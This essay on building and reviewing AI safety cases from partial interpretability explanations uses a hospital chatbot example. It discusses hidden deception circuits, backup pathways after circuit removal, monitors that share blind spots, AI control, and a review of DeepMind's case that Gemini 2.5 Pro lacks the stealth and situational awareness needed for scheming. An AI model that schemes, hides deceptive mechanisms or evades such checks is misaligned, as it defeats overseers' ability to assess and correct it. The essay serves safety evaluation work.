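The most obvious objection to a patchwork is that it leaves some inputs uncovered. Suppose that the hospital has forty explanations, each covering a separate 2% of the questions patients ask. Each implies that the chatbot will not recommend a dangerous dose, and is wrong about this at most once in 1,000 questions. The guaranteed limit on harm is:

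limit = covered share × highest error rate + uncovered share

= 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 = 0.2008, or 20.08%

Almost all of this limit comes from the uncovered fifth. For every million questions, the limit allows 800 dangerous answers from the covered part and 200,000 from the rest. The actual number may be lower, but the forty explanations cannot rule out that many. Making the explanations perfect would lower the limit only to 20%.

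| Share of questions covered | Limit if each explanation is wrong at most once in 1,000 questions | Limit if every explanation is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.08% | 20% |
| 99% | 1.10% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 0% |

For a limit below 1 in 10,000, even perfect explanations would have to cover more than 99.99% of questions. The last questions to be covered may also be the most varied. If each new explanation covered only 2% of the remaining questions, the hospital would need 377 more explanations to reach that level.

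One reply is to test the uncovered fifth. If the hospital drew 30,000 questions at random from it and found no dangerous answers, it could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers there was below about 1 in 10,000. The upper limit on the rate for all questions would then fall from 20.08% to about 0.08%.

This reply is effective, but it raises doubts about what the explanations contribute. If the hospital had drawn its 30,000 questions from all use and got equally good results, it could have supported a limit of about 1 in 10,000 without any explanations. Simple testing can therefore do better than this patchwork for ordinary use. The explanations are more useful when random testing is unreliable, because the model behaves differently in tests, malicious users look for its weaknesses or the harm is very rare. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher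 Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but will occur about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

The coverage figure also may not hold for malicious users. The forty explanations cover 80% of the questions patients ask, but someone who wants a dangerous answer can choose every question from the other 20%.

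Another reply is to stop the chatbot from answering uncovered questions. Even with perfect explanations, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require a filter that let through fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of those questions. The hospital would also have to turn away a fifth of its patients' questions. An author can make almost any case look sound by excluding enough difficult inputs, so Barrett and colleagues recommend asking whether a case is sound only because its author has narrowed the system's boundary.

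Filters protect only the use that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of this kind, and an explanation of how the filters work would not have revealed that they were off.

### Explanations that are right separately but not together

Each narrow explanation may be correct, yet the processes they describe may cause harm when they interact. Suppose patients can send the chatbot a letter from their doctor. One explanation correctly describes how the chatbot summarises letters, including any doses they mention. Another correctly describes how it uses doses from earlier in the conversation to answer questions. Neither process is dangerous alone, but together they can turn a misprinted dose in a letter into a dangerous recommendation.

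Checking all the combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 40 explanations form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The risk also grows with the length of a conversation. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to at most one covered question in 1,000, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a conversation with 20 such questions is at most 2%.

Engineers already have a partial solution. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes assessing whether each part of a system could cause unacceptable harm alone, then looking for harm from interactions between the parts. The hospital could reduce the second task by limiting what information passes from one part to another. If the chatbot could never use a figure from a letter when recommending a dose, the dangerous combination could not occur. The hospital would still need to test the complete system, for the same reason Mitchell's biologists have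 to combine their models of an insect colony.

This remedy works better for separate programs than for parts of one neural network, where an engineer cannot close a connection and assume that the rest will behave as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that after a developer removes the circuit for a harmful behaviour, a backup pathway may take over. Feakins and colleagues raise a related concern about dividing a safety case by stage, with a separate case for the initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

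### Methods that share an error

If three independent methods each miss an unsafe model 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each method's misses come from a fault that all three share. All three will then miss the model about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Their agreement is still evidence, but much weaker than agreement between independent methods.

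Methods for examining neural networks can easily share faults. An attribution graph and a monitor may depend on the same sparse dictionary, so a concept missing from the dictionary will be missing from both. Seth and Sankarapu's three kinds of evidence would all come from one model and might use the same prompts. If those prompts included no disguised requests, all three could look good even for a model that answers them.

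Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal, because internal evidence could create the same false confidence as behavioural tests. They reply that several different methods are still better than one, and that if the trial fails, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

Researchers can also measure how far methods share errors. They could train 100 models with known hidden faults and record which faults each method misses. Suppose three methods each miss the faults in ten models. Their agreement is valuable if those sets of ten don't overlap, but the second and third methods add nothing if all three miss the same ten. As with Levins's robust results, the number of agreeing methods matters less than how they differ. This test gives only an estimate, because planted faults may differ from those that arise in ordinary training.

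### A model that changes after people explain it

Developers update models often, and an explanation may no longer hold after an update. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also noted that the argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

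The way people use a model changes too. If the uncovered share of the hospital's questions grew from 20% to 25%, the limit on harm would rise above 25%, even if the model stayed the same.

If an update affects only three of the 40 explanations in a patchwork, researchers can keep the other 37, whereas a single complete explanation might need revision throughout. But to find out which three were affected, they have to recheck all 40. Automated checks would make this practical. For each explanation, the developer could keep a set of test questions and a prediction of how the model's activations should change in an experiment, then run the questions and the experiment after every update.

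Model updates deserve more suspicion when they might add abilities that the safety case assumes the model lacks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation. The reviewers pointed out that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them. They recommended that the safety case specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

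### "Nothing else in the model causes this harm"

The replies so far can narrow the gaps between explanations, but one difficulty remains even when each explanation is correct, independent and up to date. Suppose researchers find a circuit that makes a model give dangerous advice, and the developer disables it. The model is safe only if nothing else in it has the same effect, which is a claim about the whole model, including the parts nobody has explained.

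Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's calculations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. There may be one in the other 70%. Choosing the most relevant parts to examine only partly solves this. A team might study the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most closely related to harm and find that none of them causes deception, but a feature with a harmless label might still do so. The finding is weak evidence when nobody knows how much the method misses. It would be weaker still if the team looked only at a stand-in model, because the original may use a mechanism that the stand-in lacks.

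Barez and colleagues recommend reporting results more precisely, for example that "no deception circuit was found" among the parts with the top 10% of influence scores. This wording is accurate, but it does not support the conclusion that the model is not deceptive.

A compact proof covers the whole model because it assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. So far, however, such proofs have given useful bounds only for very small networks.

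Developers can make a similar claim about the ways harm could occur. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and claims that other pathways add little risk. Even if the evidence about the eight is good, the report's conclusion depends on the claim about other pathways, which is only as strong as the search for them.

### One step that every harmful action must pass

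An author can avoid explaining the whole model if every harmful action has to pass through a single step. The hospital could redesign its chatbot so that, for every dose, the model chooses an entry from the database and separate software copies the dose into the answer. The hospital would then need to explain only how the model chooses an entry, which it might do by matching the patient's medicine, age and weight.

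Suppose this explanation covers every question and the model chooses a dangerous entry at most once in 1,000. The limit on harm is then 0.1%, about 200 times lower than with the forty explanations. Another program could reject doses above the maximum for the patient's age. If it caught at least 95% of the dangerous entries, the limit would fall to 1 in 20,000.

The single explanation covers much less of the model's behaviour than the forty explanations, because it deals with only one decision. But it covers that decision for every question, whereas the forty left out a fifth of all questions. For a safety claim, complete coverage of the relevant decision matters more than detailed knowledge of the model's other behaviour. Complete coverage may still be difficult to achieve, because unfamiliar questions can make the model choose in a way that nobody expected.

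The safety case also depends on the model being unable to bypass the step. The model might write "take twice as many as usual" without giving a number. If 0.5% of questions allowed this, the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The hospital could prevent this by restricting the model to approved sentences when it discusses doses.

Engineers can check a restriction of this kind by inspecting ordinary software. They have much less reason to trust a claim that all harmful behaviour passes through one component inside the model, because the model may have backups, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A safety case is therefore stronger when something outside the model enforces the step. This is close to AI control, in which developers try to limit the harm a model could do even if it has bad goals. Seth and Sankarapu regard control and internal evidence as complementary, because safeguards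 that limit harm do not show whether the model has hidden objectives.

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a claim about a necessary step can fail. Its main claims are that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, nobody has to examine every way the model might cause harm.

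The outside reviewers looked for counter-examples to the first part. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both events required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not exceptional stealth. They are good evidence against another of DeepMind's assumptions, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Because both were accidents, they do not prove that a saboteur could have done the same without hiding.

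The second part also had problems. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also found that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than one would expect from their number.

### What a reviewer should require

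A patchwork can support a safety case if its author does the following:

1. State exactly which harm the case rules out, for which system, users and setting. DeepMind's outside reviewers could not tell what counted as severe harm or whether the "model" included its tools and memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

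2. Report what share of use the explanations cover and how anyone measured it. The reviewer should assume that uncovered inputs lead to harm unless tests, filters or other evidence limit the risk.

3. Give an error rate for each explanation and the conditions under which it holds. Researchers should measure the rate on inputs that they did not use to develop the explanation, including some from people who are trying to make it fail.

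4. Show that each simplification is accurate enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues use a term for such idealisations, "felicitous falsehoods", and ask authors to justify each one.

5. Show that agreeing methods do not share the same errors, for example by testing them on models with planted faults. Someone other than the developer should set the passing scores before the tests begin.

6. Test the pieces together, including over long conversations or tasks, and explain which interactions the tests leave out.

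7. Identify every claim of the form "nothing else causes this harm", and support it with a restriction outside the model wherever possible. If the case depends on a necessary step, the reviewer should look for ways around it before examining the explanation of the step.

8. Name the changes to the model, its tools or its use that would invalidate the case, and set a date by which it expires even if nobody notices a change.

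9. List what nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues suggest recording, for each item, how well the decision-maker grasps it and whether the decision depends on it. The hospital can approve its chatbot without knowing how it chooses a greeting, but not without knowing whether it can write its own doses.

10. Give outside reviewers enough access and time to check the case. For a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and other materials. DeepMind's outside reviewers had little contact with the company, and six people still needed about four months of full-time work between them for a single round of comments.
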